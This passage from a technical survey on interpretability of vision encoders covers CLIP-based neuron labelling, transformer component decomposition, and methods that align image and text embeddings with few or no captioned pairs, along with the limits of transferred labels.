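One test of this method used the output units of a ResNet-50, whose correct names are known. With the 1,000 class names as candidates and ImageNet photographs as probes, the method named 95% of the units correctly. Plain cosine similarity between activations and word scores named only 16% correctly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The measure that reached 95% uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most. It favours words that fit all of them and penalizes words that also fit the top images of many other units.

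Accuracy also depends on the probe images. It fell to 46% with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs, but the method still gave the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units, presumably from images that shared something with the breed.

Output units are the easiest case, since training assigned each one a single class and the correct name was on the list. For 500 randomly chosen units, Oikarinen and Weng found the description a good match 65.5% of the time. The method always returns a word, even if the unit has no single meaning. It also averages over positions in the image, so it may label a wheel detector "car". As with the linear map, CLIP has to recognize the concept. The main tests used supervised ResNets, but the procedure could equally label a sparse feature in DINOv2, since it needs only one activation per image.

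### Naming the parts of a transformer

A transformer's final embedding is a sum of contributions from its components. These include attention heads, which move information between image patches, and small networks called MLPs, which process each patch separately. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this sum to describe CLIP's components in words, since each contribution lies in the space CLIP uses for both images and text.

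Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to DINO, DINOv2 and three supervised transformers: DeiT, Swin and MaxViT. They fit a separate linear map to CLIP for each component, so that the mapped contributions add up to an embedding in the same direction as CLIP's. Many sets of maps could produce the same total, so they also penalize maps that depart from a rotation. They prove that only rotations, all scaled by the same factor, preserve the relative sizes of features both within and between components.

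They tested the labels on DeiT, whose own class vectors provide a reference. For each component, they listed the ten ImageNet class names that best described how its output varied, once using DeiT's class vectors and once using CLIP's text embeddings after mapping. On average, 18.5% of the names matched exactly. The figure fell to 15.5% without the rotation penalty, and to 8% with a single map for all components, as in Moayeri and colleagues' method. Ten names picked at random would match 1% of the time, so the maps do better than chance, but most names still differed. Some of the mismatches were close, such as a related piece of furniture. This check isn't possible for DINO and DINOv2, which have no class vectors.

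Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that many components often encode the same feature, and that one component may encode several features. They therefore score how important each component is for each feature instead of giving each component a single label.

### Using a language model's labelled features

Language models already have large sets of sparse features with text labels. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses these labeled features for images. The researchers keep a vision encoder and a language model frozen, and train a linear layer that turns the encoder's patch embeddings into inputs for the language model. The training rewards correct text about the image, as usual, but also requires the language model's existing sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the image inputs. The researchers can then look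 up the labels of the sparse features an image activates.

They tested CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, another encoder trained without text. To judge the labels, they gave a second language model the image and the labels of the three most active features, and counted a match if at least one label described something visible. This test is lenient, since two of the three labels can be wrong. For DINOv2 with a small Gemma model, the added requirement roughly tripled the match rate on average.

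A stricter test was whether the patch that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the object's bounding box. With the same Gemma model, it did 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and only 20% for CLIP. Editing the labeled features also changed the language model's answers as expected. For example, subtracting the "cat" feature from the patches showing a cat could remove the cat from the description. On a scale from 0 to 2, such removals scored 1.43 with DINOv2, but 0.22 when training omitted the sparse autoencoder.

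These results are good evidence that the labels describe the image inputs inside the language model, but much weaker evidence about DINOv2's own units. The linear layer was trained on more than a million image–text examples, and the language model processes its output further before the sparse autoencoder is applied. A "cat" feature found this way is a feature of the language model, and DINOv2 may have no single unit corresponding to it.

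## Linking images and text with few pairs or none

Kravets and colleagues used more than a million image–text examples to connect DINOv2 to a language model. Other methods connect a vision encoder trained without text to a separately trained text encoder, using far fewer captions or none. Because these methods don't need CLIP, they can help with concepts that CLIP handles badly, and they avoid the objection that a fitted map only copies CLIP's labels. Below, a "pair" means an image and its caption, not one image passed through two encoders.

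### Captioned images as anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each item by its similarities to a fixed set of reference items, called anchors. With n anchors a₁ to aₙ, the relative representation of an item x is

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₙ))

Rotating or uniformly rescaling the embedding space doesn't change any angles, so r(x) stays the same. Shifting it does, so the embeddings should be centred first. Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on two models of English words, with 300 random words as anchors. Across about 20,000 words, the average cosine similarity between a word's two embeddings was 0.01 before the conversion and 0.86 after it.

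The same idea can link images to text if every anchor is an image with its caption. *ASIF* (Norelli, Fumero et al., 2022) uses a vision encoder to compare a new image with the anchor images, and a text encoder to compare each candidate caption with the anchor captions. The image and each caption then have a list of similarity scores, one per anchor, in the same order. If similar images tend to have similar captions, the right caption should have nearly the same list as the image.

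Here is an invented example with three anchors, in which the new image shows a tiger.

| Anchor image and caption | Tiger photograph | "a tiger in long grass" | "a striped sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, "a zebra on the savannah" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Horse, "a brown horse in a stable" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Shirt, "a striped shirt on a hanger" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The photograph's column has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the first caption's column and 0.78 with the second's, so the method picks the tiger caption. ASIF also sharpens each column by keeping only its k highest similarities and raising them to a power p. With k = 2 and p = 2, the photograph's column becomes (0.36, 0, 0.16) and the two cosine similarities become 0.86 and 0.50.

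Norelli and colleagues tested ASIF with 1.6 million anchors from the web, k = 800 and p = 8. With DINO as the vision encoder, ASIF classified 53.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 68.6% for a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs. With a supervised encoder it reached 60.9%, but that encoder had already learned ImageNet's classes. With only 10,000 anchors, accuracy was 18%.

The choice of anchors can matter more than their number. On satellite images in ten classes, ASIF with DINO scored 29.4%, well below CLIP's 54.1%. Adding 100 captioned satellite images as anchors raised its score to 82.2%. That is about ten examples per class if they were evenly spread, so the gain is similar to what training a small classifier would give. But adding anchors requires no training, and deleting a bad one is just as easy. Someone can also trace each prediction to particular captioned images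 and inspect them.

#### What anchors lose

Before the sharpening step, comparing lists of similarities amounts to using a particular linear map. Let the rows of X be the anchor images' embeddings and the rows of Y the anchor captions' embeddings, all scaled to unit length. For a new image x and a caption y, the dot product of the two lists is

(Xx) · (Yy) = xᵀ(XᵀY)y

The anchors therefore act through the matrix XᵀY. Orthogonal Procrustes replaces this matrix with the nearest rotation, while least squares uses (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. Suppose brightness has a variance of 100 and stripes a variance of 1 in both encoders. If we ignore the scaling to unit length, XᵀY gives brightness 100 times the weight of stripes, whereas the other two maps weight them equally. This may be why anchors lost so much information about left and right on the chest X-rays, while a linear map kept most of it.

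### A small layer trained on thousands of pairs

With tens of thousands of pairs, one can train a linear layer on top of each frozen encoder so that images land near their own captions. But a layer trained on so little data may distort what the encoders learned from millions of examples. Gröger, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You*, add a penalty for such distortion. For each image, they convert its similarities to all the other images into probabilities, before and after the linear layer. The penalty grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. They do the same for captions. They also search for the pair of encoder layers, one from each encoder, with the highest neighbour overlap, instead of always joining the last layers.

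They trained on 80,000 pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and joined a very large Vision Transformer to the text encoder RoBERTa. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. The last column is the share of Flickr photographs for which the right caption ranked first.

| Training of the linear layers | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Pet breeds | Flickr captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
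| Last layers | 9.9 | 85.5 | 7.0 | 32.5 |
| Most similar layers | 10.5 | 89.0 | 4.9 | 35.3 |
| Most similar layers, with the penalty | 24.7 | 96.3 | 13.2 | 65.8 |

Most of the gain came from the penalty, not from the choice of layers. Small nonlinear networks did hardly better than linear layers (25.1% on ImageNet), so a more flexible map wouldn't fix the remaining errors. The captions are a more likely cause. COCO captions often mention dogs but rarely their breeds, which is enough detail for the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10 but far too little for pet breeds. Gröger and colleagues found that a few labelled examples per class from the target domain closed much of the gap to models trained on hundreds of millions of pairs. For someone captioning a few thousand images, it is probably best to choose ones that show the concepts to be labelled.

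### A text encoder trained for DINOv2

With millions of image-text pairs, one can freeze the vision encoder and train a text encoder to match it, an approach called locked-image tuning (LiT). In the results that Norelli and colleagues collected, LiT reached 66.9% on ImageNet with 10 million public pairs, while a CLIP model trained from scratch on 15 million reached 31.3%. The frozen encoder's earlier training presumably explains most of that difference.

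Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024), in *DINOv2 Meets Text*, found that plain LiT worked poorly with DINOv2 on tasks that need fine detail. DINOv2 gives one embedding for the whole image and one for each patch. In their method, dino.txt, the new transformer blocks process all these embeddings, and the text encoder learns to match the whole-image embedding joined to the average of the patch embeddings. Half of each text embedding therefore corresponds to the patch average, and comparing that half of the embedding for "zebra" with individual patches shows where the zebra is in the picture. Moayeri and colleagues used the linear map to CLIP only to score the image as a whole.

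Jose and colleagues also selected their training data so that neither common captions nor common kinds of image dominated. Earlier methods selected data using only the captions, and web captions often don't describe the picture.

The new blocks matter for anyone who wants to interpret DINOv2 itself. They are nonlinear and trained on captions, and a text label from dino.txt corresponds to a direction in their output, not in DINOv2's original embedding space. The label is still suitable for finding zebras in photographs.

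### Moving text labels between CLIP-like models

Once an encoder has a text encoder of its own, its labels become much easier to move. Gupta and colleagues, whose image-fitted rotations also aligned text, prove why this should happen. Let f and g be one model's image and text encoders, and f̃ and g̃ the other's, all with embeddings of unit length and the same width d. Assume that the two models agree on every image–text similarity:

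f(x) · g(y) = f̃(x) · g̃(y)

1. Choose d texts whose embeddings are linearly independent in the second model, and put their embeddings in the columns of G for the first model and G̃ for the second.
2. For any image x, the assumption gives Gᵀf(x) = G̃ᵀf̃(x). Therefore f̃(x) = Af(x), where A = (G̃ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀ, so the image embeddings differ by a linear map.
3. All image embeddings have length 1 in both models, so A doesn't change their length. If the images are varied enough, only a rotation or reflection can do that.
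4. Substituting Af(x) for f̃(x) in the assumption gives f(x) · g(y) = f(x) · Aᵀg̃(y) for every image. If the images span the space, g̃(y) = Ag(y), so the texts follow the same rotation.

The representations of real models match only approximately, but fitting the rotation took surprisingly few images. Between CLIP and FLAVA, another image–text model, a rotation fitted on photographs of 10 to 15 pet breeds came close to full accuracy on the other breeds. A rotation fitted on pets also worked well on Caltech-101, a collection of images of mostly everyday objects. Someone with a large collection of CLIP labels could therefore move them to a newer model without captioning anything.

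Plain DINO has no text encoder g̃, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test DINOv2 with dino.txt. They tested classification but not fine-grained search, so labels for subtle attributes would need a separate check.

### Matching captions to images by their similarities

CKA depends on which caption is paired with which image. Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, measured it between DINOv2's embeddings of 5,000 COCO photographs and a text encoder's embeddings of their captions. It was 0.72 with the correct pairing, 0.46 after they shuffled a fifth of the items and 0.01 after they shuffled all of them. This suggests that a lost pairing could be recovered by searching for the caption order that makes the two tables of similarities agree best.

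Let Xᵢⱼ be the similarity of images i and j, and Yₖₗ the similarity of captions k and l. One version of the problem is to find the assignment π of captions to images that minimizes

Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))²

Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. It is difficult because how well a caption fits one image depends on how all the other captions are assigned. Ten captions can be matched to ten images in about 3.6 million ways, and 100 captions to 100 images in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways.

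Maniparambil and colleagues made the search easier by supplying 320 correct pairs, then matched another 500 photographs to their captions. With DINOv2, their method got 66.0% right, compared with 47.7% for relative representations, 45.1% for a linear map fitted on 320 pairs and 97.1% for CLIP. The linear map was at a disadvantage because 320 pairs can't determine a map from embeddings of 1,024 numbers. Matching also benefits from elimination because each caption belongs to exactly one photograph, whereas a text label such as "striped" may apply to half the images or to none. In classifying photographs into 100 ImageNet classes, where images can share a class, the linear map did better (73.5%) than their similarity-based method (67.7%).

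#### Ten classes without any pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, used no known pairs. To keep the problem small, they averaged the embeddings of all the images in a class, did the same for several phrases containing the class's name, and matched the averages. With ten classes, they could check every possible way to pair images with names. Using DINOv2's image embeddings, they matched classes to their names with up to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 100% on a similar dataset with sharper pictures, compared with 10% for guessing on either dataset.

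For this test, the researchers had already sorted the images by class, though without naming the classes. When they used a clustering algorithm to form the groups instead, the best combination of encoders classified 51.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

They also matched larger sets of classes, often accurately for up to about 40 classes. However, they had used the correct pairing to choose the sets on which images and text agreed best. The result therefore shows only that such sets exist, not that an arbitrary list of 40 labels would match.

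#### Symmetries and near-ties

Similarity tables can't distinguish between two concepts that have the same similarities to everything else. Suppose the concepts are zebra, horse and lorry, and the distance between zebra and horse is 0.30 in both encoders. The other distances are:

| | Zebra to lorry | Horse to lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Text | 0.91 | 0.89 |

If all four numbers were equal, swapping "zebra" and "horse" would change nothing, and no algorithm could find the right answer. With the numbers shown, the correct match scores 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.0010, while the swapped match scores 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. A search that always finds the lowest score would therefore return the wrong labels.

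A fourth concept, such as a striped shirt, might fix this if both encoders placed it nearer to zebras than to horses. But each added concept multiplies the number of possible orders, and a long list of similar concepts contains many near-ties. Two breeds of terrier are harder to tell apart by this method than zebras and lorries.

The search can also stop before it reaches the lowest objective value. On ten classes, one standard approximate solver reached an average of 0.55, much closer to the minimum of 0.32 than to the 1.81 of random orders, but it matched only 38% of the classes correctly. The solvers that always found the minimum matched all of them. Schnaus and colleagues' solver could prove that it had found the minimum for up to 40 classes, but its running time grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of classes.

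### From ten classes to a thousand

Researchers could handle larger vocabularies once they looked for a single map between the whole image and text spaces instead of matching classes. They score such a map by the average fraction of captions ranked above an image's true caption, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

An early method of this kind, vec2vec, was designed to translate between text encoders. It trains a translator adversarially, until a second network can't distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. It also requires cycle consistency, meaning that an embedding translated into the other space and back should return to where it started. Cycle consistency can't identify the right translation by itself, since a map that swaps zebras with horses, followed by its inverse, also returns every embedding to its start. The successor to vec2vec, mini-vec2vec, replaces the adversarial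 training with matched clusters and a linear map.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, built on mini-vec2vec. Their method, GeoWarP, works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 images and 10,000 unrelated captions, and group each set into 30 clusters.
2. Match the image clusters to the text clusters by solving a quadratic assignment problem that maximizes CKA.
3. Repeat this 30 times on new samples and average the results to get a rough map.
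4. Use the map to match individual images to captions, fit a rotation to these matches by orthogonal Procrustes, and match again with the new rotation. Do this 100 times.

Mini-vec2vec was almost perfect between pairs of text encoders, with an average error of 0.0003, while vec2vec averaged 0.41. Matching images to text is much harder. Across 21 pairings of a vision model with a language model on COCO, vec2vec was generally close to chance, mini-vec2vec averaged 0.223 and GeoWarP averaged 0.154. At an error of 0.154, about 1,540 of every 10,000 captions rank above the right one, compared with six for CLIP. GeoWarP still classified 47.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly on average, so its map captured broad categories.

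The images and captions came from the same dataset, which could have helped the method. With captions from a different dataset, the average error rose to 0.236, mostly because one language model did badly on the new captions. The method therefore doesn't depend on a hidden pairing, but the two collections must cover similar subjects.

#### Pooling several encoders

GeoWarP works for some combinations and fails outright for others, which its average doesn't show. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, counted an error above 0.05 as a failure and found that GeoWarP failed in 68 of 105 runs. Their own method, ConsensusAlign, uses several vision encoders to embed the same images and several text encoders to embed the same texts, so the correspondence within images and within texts is known exactly without extra work.

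They concatenate the vision encoders' embeddings of each image and reduce the result to 768 principal components, then do the same for text. GeoWarP's alternating procedure fits a single rotation between the two pooled spaces. They also fit a rotation from each encoder into its pool, which is easy because the encoder and the pool represent the same items. A new image then needs only one vision encoder and one matrix.

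| Method | Image–text pairs | Average error | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Right Flickr caption first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoWarP | 0 | 0.146 | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| ConsensusAlign | 0 | 0.010 | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| Rotation fitted on true pairs | 41,391 | 0.004 | 19.3% | 36.0% |

ConsensusAlign had no failures in 105 runs. An accuracy of 12.1% is far too low for labelling photographs, but guessing would give 0.1%, and the vision encoders in these tests had never been trained with captions. The rotation fitted on true pairs reached 19.3%, so blind matching recovered more than half of what a rotation could achieve with this data. Aircraft models and traffic signs remained difficult with or without pairs.

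MAE was again an outlier. When Yin and colleagues attached new encoders to the finished pool, I-JEPA had an error of 0.015, while MAE had an error of 0.037 with its whole-image embedding and 0.181 with its averaged patch embeddings. Including MAE in the pool from the start could make the whole alignment collapse unless they gave less weight to encoders that agreed poorly with the rest.

#### When the correct map scores worse

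Yin and colleagues' results also help to separate failed searches from misleading scores. In 44 of GeoWarP's 48 milder failures, the map from ConsensusAlign scored higher on GeoWarP's own objective, so a better search would have helped. This happened in only 2 of the 17 failures close to chance, where the wrong map usually scored higher, as in the example with the lorry.

The results were similar for X-rays and other medical images with captions. A rotation fitted on true pairs had an error of 0.15, so a fairly good map existed. Blind matching stayed at chance, with or without pooling. Its objective gave the useless maps better scores than the good one, so more computing time can't fix the problem.

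Such failures are hard to predict. Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA between two spaces predicted GeoWarP's error, with a rank correlation of −0.82 across a range of scientific fields. But computing CKA requires known pairs, which aren't available in blind matching. Yin and colleagues instead checked whether other combinations of encoders, aligned separately, produced the same matches. On COCO, this agreement separated failed maps from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.873 for the objective. However, the right cutoff varied between collections, and one chosen on COCO wrongly flagged 13 of 20 good maps elsewhere.

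### Choosing between these methods and CLIP

For ordinary photographs and English labels, the linear map to CLIP is usually better because it needs only unlabelled images. The ImageNet results show how many image-text pairs are needed without CLIP. The encoders and training data differ from row to row, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Method | Image–text pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
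|---|---|---|
| ConsensusAlign | 0 | 12.1% |
| Linear layers with the neighbourhood penalty | 80,000 | 24.7% |
| ASIF with DINO | 1.6 million | 53.0% |
| LiT | 10 million | 66.9% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 68.6% |

Yin and colleagues also added CLIP's image and text encoders to the pool in ConsensusAlign. Average accuracy on ten datasets was then 24.9%, compared with 21.9% for Moayeri and colleagues' map. But Moayeri and colleagues' map was better at finding the right photograph for a caption (30.8% against 23.9%), which is closer to how people use a text label to search a collection.

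The case for avoiding CLIP is strongest where its text encoder fails. Maniparambil and colleagues kept CLIP's vision encoder but replaced its English text encoder with a multilingual one, linking the two through 320 pairs. This combination ranked the right Korean caption in the top five for 53.4% of photographs, compared with 3.3% for CLIP. In English, CLIP did much better, with 92.5% compared with 69.0%. Anchors are a good option for a specialised field with a few hundred captioned images, especially if the captions will change or someone has to justify each label. A text encoder trained for DINOv2 is worthwhile mainly when labels have to be located within an image.

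Even a few pairs are worth collecting before trying to match images and text without any. With DINOv2 and one language model, GeoWarP with 20 pairs matched or beat five of seven other methods with 1,000. This combination was favourable, since it reached 79.6% on CIFAR-10 with no pairs, against an average of 47.4%. The pairs can also be used to check whether the map works, which is very difficult without them.

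Blind matching is more useful as evidence about the encoders than as a way to label images. GeoWarP can only rotate embeddings, so it can't amplify faint directions, and it is given no correct matches. Its successes are good evidence that the vision and text encoders already arranged broad categories in much the same way.

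## Concepts that encoders represent differently

Blind matching relies mainly on broad categories, but many useful labels are more specific or more abstract, or describe details that captions leave out. The receiving encoder may lack the concept behind such a label, represent it in a form that a linear map can't recover, or group the same images differently.

### What a transferred label does in each case

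If the receiving encoder lacks the concept, a linear map still predicts CLIP's score from whatever the encoder represents that correlates with that score. In the earlier example of stripes and dry grass, suppose the encoder represents only the grass, and that 90% of the striped things in the paired images stand in grass, compared with 10% of the plain ones. The label "striped" then becomes a grass score. Its AUROC is 0.90 on images like these, but 0.5 on new images in which stripes and grass are unrelated. If nothing in the encoder correlates with stripes, the label's direction shrinks towards zero and ranks images arbitrarily, but someone might still try to interpret the ten highest-ranked images.

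An embedding can also contain a concept that is not linearly readable. Suppose one number in an embedding is 1 for a dark shirt and −1 for a light one, and another number does the same for trousers. The label "matching outfit" applies when the two numbers are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, every weighted sum of the numbers has an AUROC of 0.5, so no linear map can transfer the label, although a small nonlinear classifier could learn it perfectly.

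When two encoders divide images differently, how well a label transfers depends on whether it is attached to a direction or a single unit. CLIP might have one feature for things people ride, while another encoder has separate features for horses, bicycles and skis. A linear map can add these features together, so a label on a direction transfers well. A label copied to the best-matching unit covers only one of them and, if the three are equally common, misses two-thirds of the images. However, if the paired images used to fit the linear map include no jet skis, they provide no basis for giving the jet-ski feature any weight in "ride", although CLIP's feature would include jet skis.

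Merging concepts causes the opposite error. If one unit responds to both zebras and striped sofas, the label "zebra" will be wrong for the sofas, though a direction that uses other units may still separate the two.

| Case | Linear classifier trained on labelled images | Small nonlinear classifier | Transferred label on a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Chance | Chance | Follows a correlated cue or ranks images arbitrarily |
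| Present but not linearly readable | Near chance | Good | Behaves as if the concept were absent |
| Split or merged differently | Good | Good | Works for the kinds of image used to fit the map |

All three cases assume that the label works in CLIP, since a map can't correct CLIP's own mistakes.

### Concepts grouped by language

Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, compared 21 image and text encoders. They trained sparse autoencoders on the encoders' activations for about 118,000 captioned COCO photographs. For each of 8,192 features in CLIP's image encoder, they found the most strongly correlated feature in each of the other encoders. They then looked for features that CLIP shares with one group of encoders but not with another, using the score

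sharedness = S × (m² − M²)

Here m is the lowest of the feature's best correlations in the first group, M is the highest in the second group, and S is the feature's total activation over all images. A feature with m = 0.6 and M = 0.3 scores 0.27 × S. One with m = 0.9 and M = 0.85 scores only 0.09 × S, because both groups share it.

The first group contained the image encoders of SigLIP 2 and DFN, another CLIP-type model. It also included a second autoencoder trained on the same CLIP model with a different random seed. The second group contained DINOv2, a supervised Vision Transformer and MambaVision, a network of a partly different design trained on ImageNet. Cornet and colleagues inspected the 81 features with the highest scores, the top 1%, and found several recurring themes:

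- Things one rides. A single feature responded to horses, skis, snowboards, bicycles, surfboards and jet skis.
- Places of origin. One feature covered elephants, zebras and giraffes, and another covered pasta, lasagne and pizza.
- Pets behaving oddly, such as cats and dogs wearing ties or sitting on laptops.
- Children of a particular age in a particular situation, such as a birthday party.
- Old photographs that were grey and blurred. Recent artistic photographs in black and white had separate features, which did not score highly.
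- Rooms and vehicles. One feature covered sinks, toilets and baths, and another covered steam, freight and high-speed trains.

Features for only zebras or only pizza did not score highly, so copying the label "zebra" to a single DINOv2 feature looks safer than copying "African animal".

To test whether language was responsible, the researchers replaced the first group with BERT and DeBERTa, two text encoders that received only the captions. The themes were very similar, and 16 of the 81 features appeared in both lists, compared with about one expected for two random sets of 81. However, both scores use the same S and the same M, which accounts for some of this overlap. Average correlations also suggest a connection with language. The activation-weighted average correlation between a CLIP image feature and its best match was 0.28 in SigLIP 2, 0.21 in DINOv2 and 0.20 in BERT. DINOv2's features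 matched CLIP's hardly better than BERT's did, even though DINOv2 received the same photographs as CLIP.

The second autoencoder guards against features that appear only by chance in one training run on CLIP, but the encoders in the other group had no such check. Li's experiments with different seeds showed that two autoencoders trained on DINOv2 can differ a good deal. DINOv2's autoencoder might therefore have missed a counterpart to any one feature on the list, though that is unlikely to explain all the themes. The score also compares single features, so it can't distinguish a concept that DINOv2 lacks from one that it splits across several features. Splitting is more plausible for "ride", since DINOv2 surely separates horses from skis.

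*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The nearest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. Anyone who copied the label "Brazil" after checking only the Brazilian pictures would have mislabelled the DINOv2 feature.

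Another of CLIP's features responded to German landmarks, football shirts and beer festivals. Stevens and colleagues found no comparable country features in DINOv2 and attribute the difference to language. The accident feature described earlier, which DINOv2 splits into parts, fits the same pattern. Captions are a likely cause, but the two encoders were also trained on different images, and CLIP's may have included more Brazilian flags. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so it is hard to know how common such differences are.

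### Details that captions leave out

A caption may mention a rabbit without saying which way it faces. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects of such omissions by collecting image pairs with cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these "CLIP-blind pairs," inspected them for visible differences, and sorted the differences into nine patterns with GPT-4's help.

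They then built a test with 15 pairs for each pattern. A model has to match two images to two short descriptions, and a pair counts as correct only if both matches are right. Guessing separately for each image would get 25% of pairs right on average. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of three CLIP-type models matched correctly.

| Pattern | CLIP | SigLIP | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
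| Presence of a specific feature | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| State and condition | 20.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Quantity and count | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Position and context | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Physical structure | 20.0 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| Written text | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Viewpoint | 13.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | 19.3 | 37.8 | 39.3 |

CLIP can score below 25% because it often gives both images the same description. In an example from *CLIP-MoE* (2024), CLIP matched two alarm clocks showing different times to "hour hand points at 10". CLIP's scores are low partly because the search began with pairs that it confused. But SigLIP and DFN were not used to select the pairs, and they also did badly on orientation, position and written text. Each pair is worth 6.7 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

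Further training on visual detail helps unevenly. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP with an image generator that had to recreate each picture from its embedding. The average score rose from 19.3% to 32.6%, but the orientation score fell from 13.3% to zero. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) adjusted CLIP to agree better with DINOv2 and gained only two to three points.

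#### Information that the text score misses

A low score doesn't prove that the encoder has discarded the detail. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, tested whether encoders could choose between captions such as "the dog is left of the cat" and "the cat is left of the dog". On one large set, the ordinary image–text scores of CLIP, DFN, MetaCLIP and SigLIP 2 were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then used the same frozen encoders differently:

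1. Compare the embedding of each image patch with the embeddings of "dog" and "cat".
2. Use these similarities to estimate the centre of each object.
3. Subtract one centre from the other and check the sign of the horizontal difference.

This raised accuracy to 90–92%. Accuracy returned to about 50% when the captions were paired with unrelated images, so the gain came from the images and not from captions being more plausible in one order. On a harder test with four choices, the method reached 74% with SigLIP 2 but only 32% with CLIP, mainly because CLIP's patches often failed to locate the objects.

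This result is less encouraging for transferring text labels than it looks, because it doesn't show that the single embedding of the whole image, where most text labels apply, still distinguishes left from right. The method already has each patch's position, so the patch embeddings only have to encode which object is there.

Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, found that linear regressions could predict the rotation of an image or object from the patch embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP and a third encoder, with an average error below 3 degrees. This contradicts Tong and others' suggestion that such encoders lose orientation altogether. But they fitted a separate regression for each set of images, which showed one scene rotated in one-degree steps, and tested it on a random fifth of the angles. Almost every test image therefore had a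 near-identical neighbour in the training data. The embedding evidently changes smoothly as a scene rotates, but there may be no single direction for "rotated" that works across scenes. The information was also spread over tens of thousands of numbers.

In these cases, a phrase is a poor way to find the concept's direction in DINOv2, even if DINOv2 represents the concept well. A classifier trained on DINOv2's representations of labelled images would avoid CLIP's weakness. The chest X-ray experiments support this, since the labels for the side of the body came from labelled images and a linear map mostly preserved them.

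*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the more objects a photograph contains, the further its CLIP embedding is from the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, photographs were about as close to those labels as images of random noise were. A threshold chosen on pictures of single objects would therefore miss many objects in crowded scenes, and a linear map that predicts CLIP's embeddings would have the same problem.

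Viewpoint also affects labels for parts of objects. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether encoders could segment objects consistently from new angles. DINOv3 did best, followed by DINOv2 and DINO. CLIP generally came next, and SigLIP 2 did substantially worse. A label for a chair's leg should therefore be more stable across viewpoints in DINOv3 than in SigLIP 2. DINOv3's features aren't necessarily better for identifying the viewpoint itself, because stable features may carry less information about it.

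### Texture, shape and low-level features

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test, which uses style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. If a network gives the shape's class n_s times and the texture's class n_t times, its shape bias is n_s / (n_s + n_t). Networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify these images by texture. Hermann and colleagues reported in 2020 that how images were cropped and altered during training affected this bias more than the training objective did. They could also decode shape from networks that mostly answered by texture.

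That last finding matters for transfer because the test measures which cue determines a network's answer, not which cues can be read from its representation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. The test images are also often unclear. When the researchers let convolutional networks choose from all the ImageNet classes, average accuracy on the original images was 4% for shape and 21% for texture. On new images that showed one cue at a time, from classes chosen to be recognisable by that cue, average accuracy was 46% for shape and 63% for texture.

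*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models recognize shape, without making shape and texture conflict. Each pair of pictures in the test is made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. Because the pieces are identical, local texture can't distinguish the two pictures. A model has to classify both correctly among nine categories, which would happen about 1% of the time by chance.

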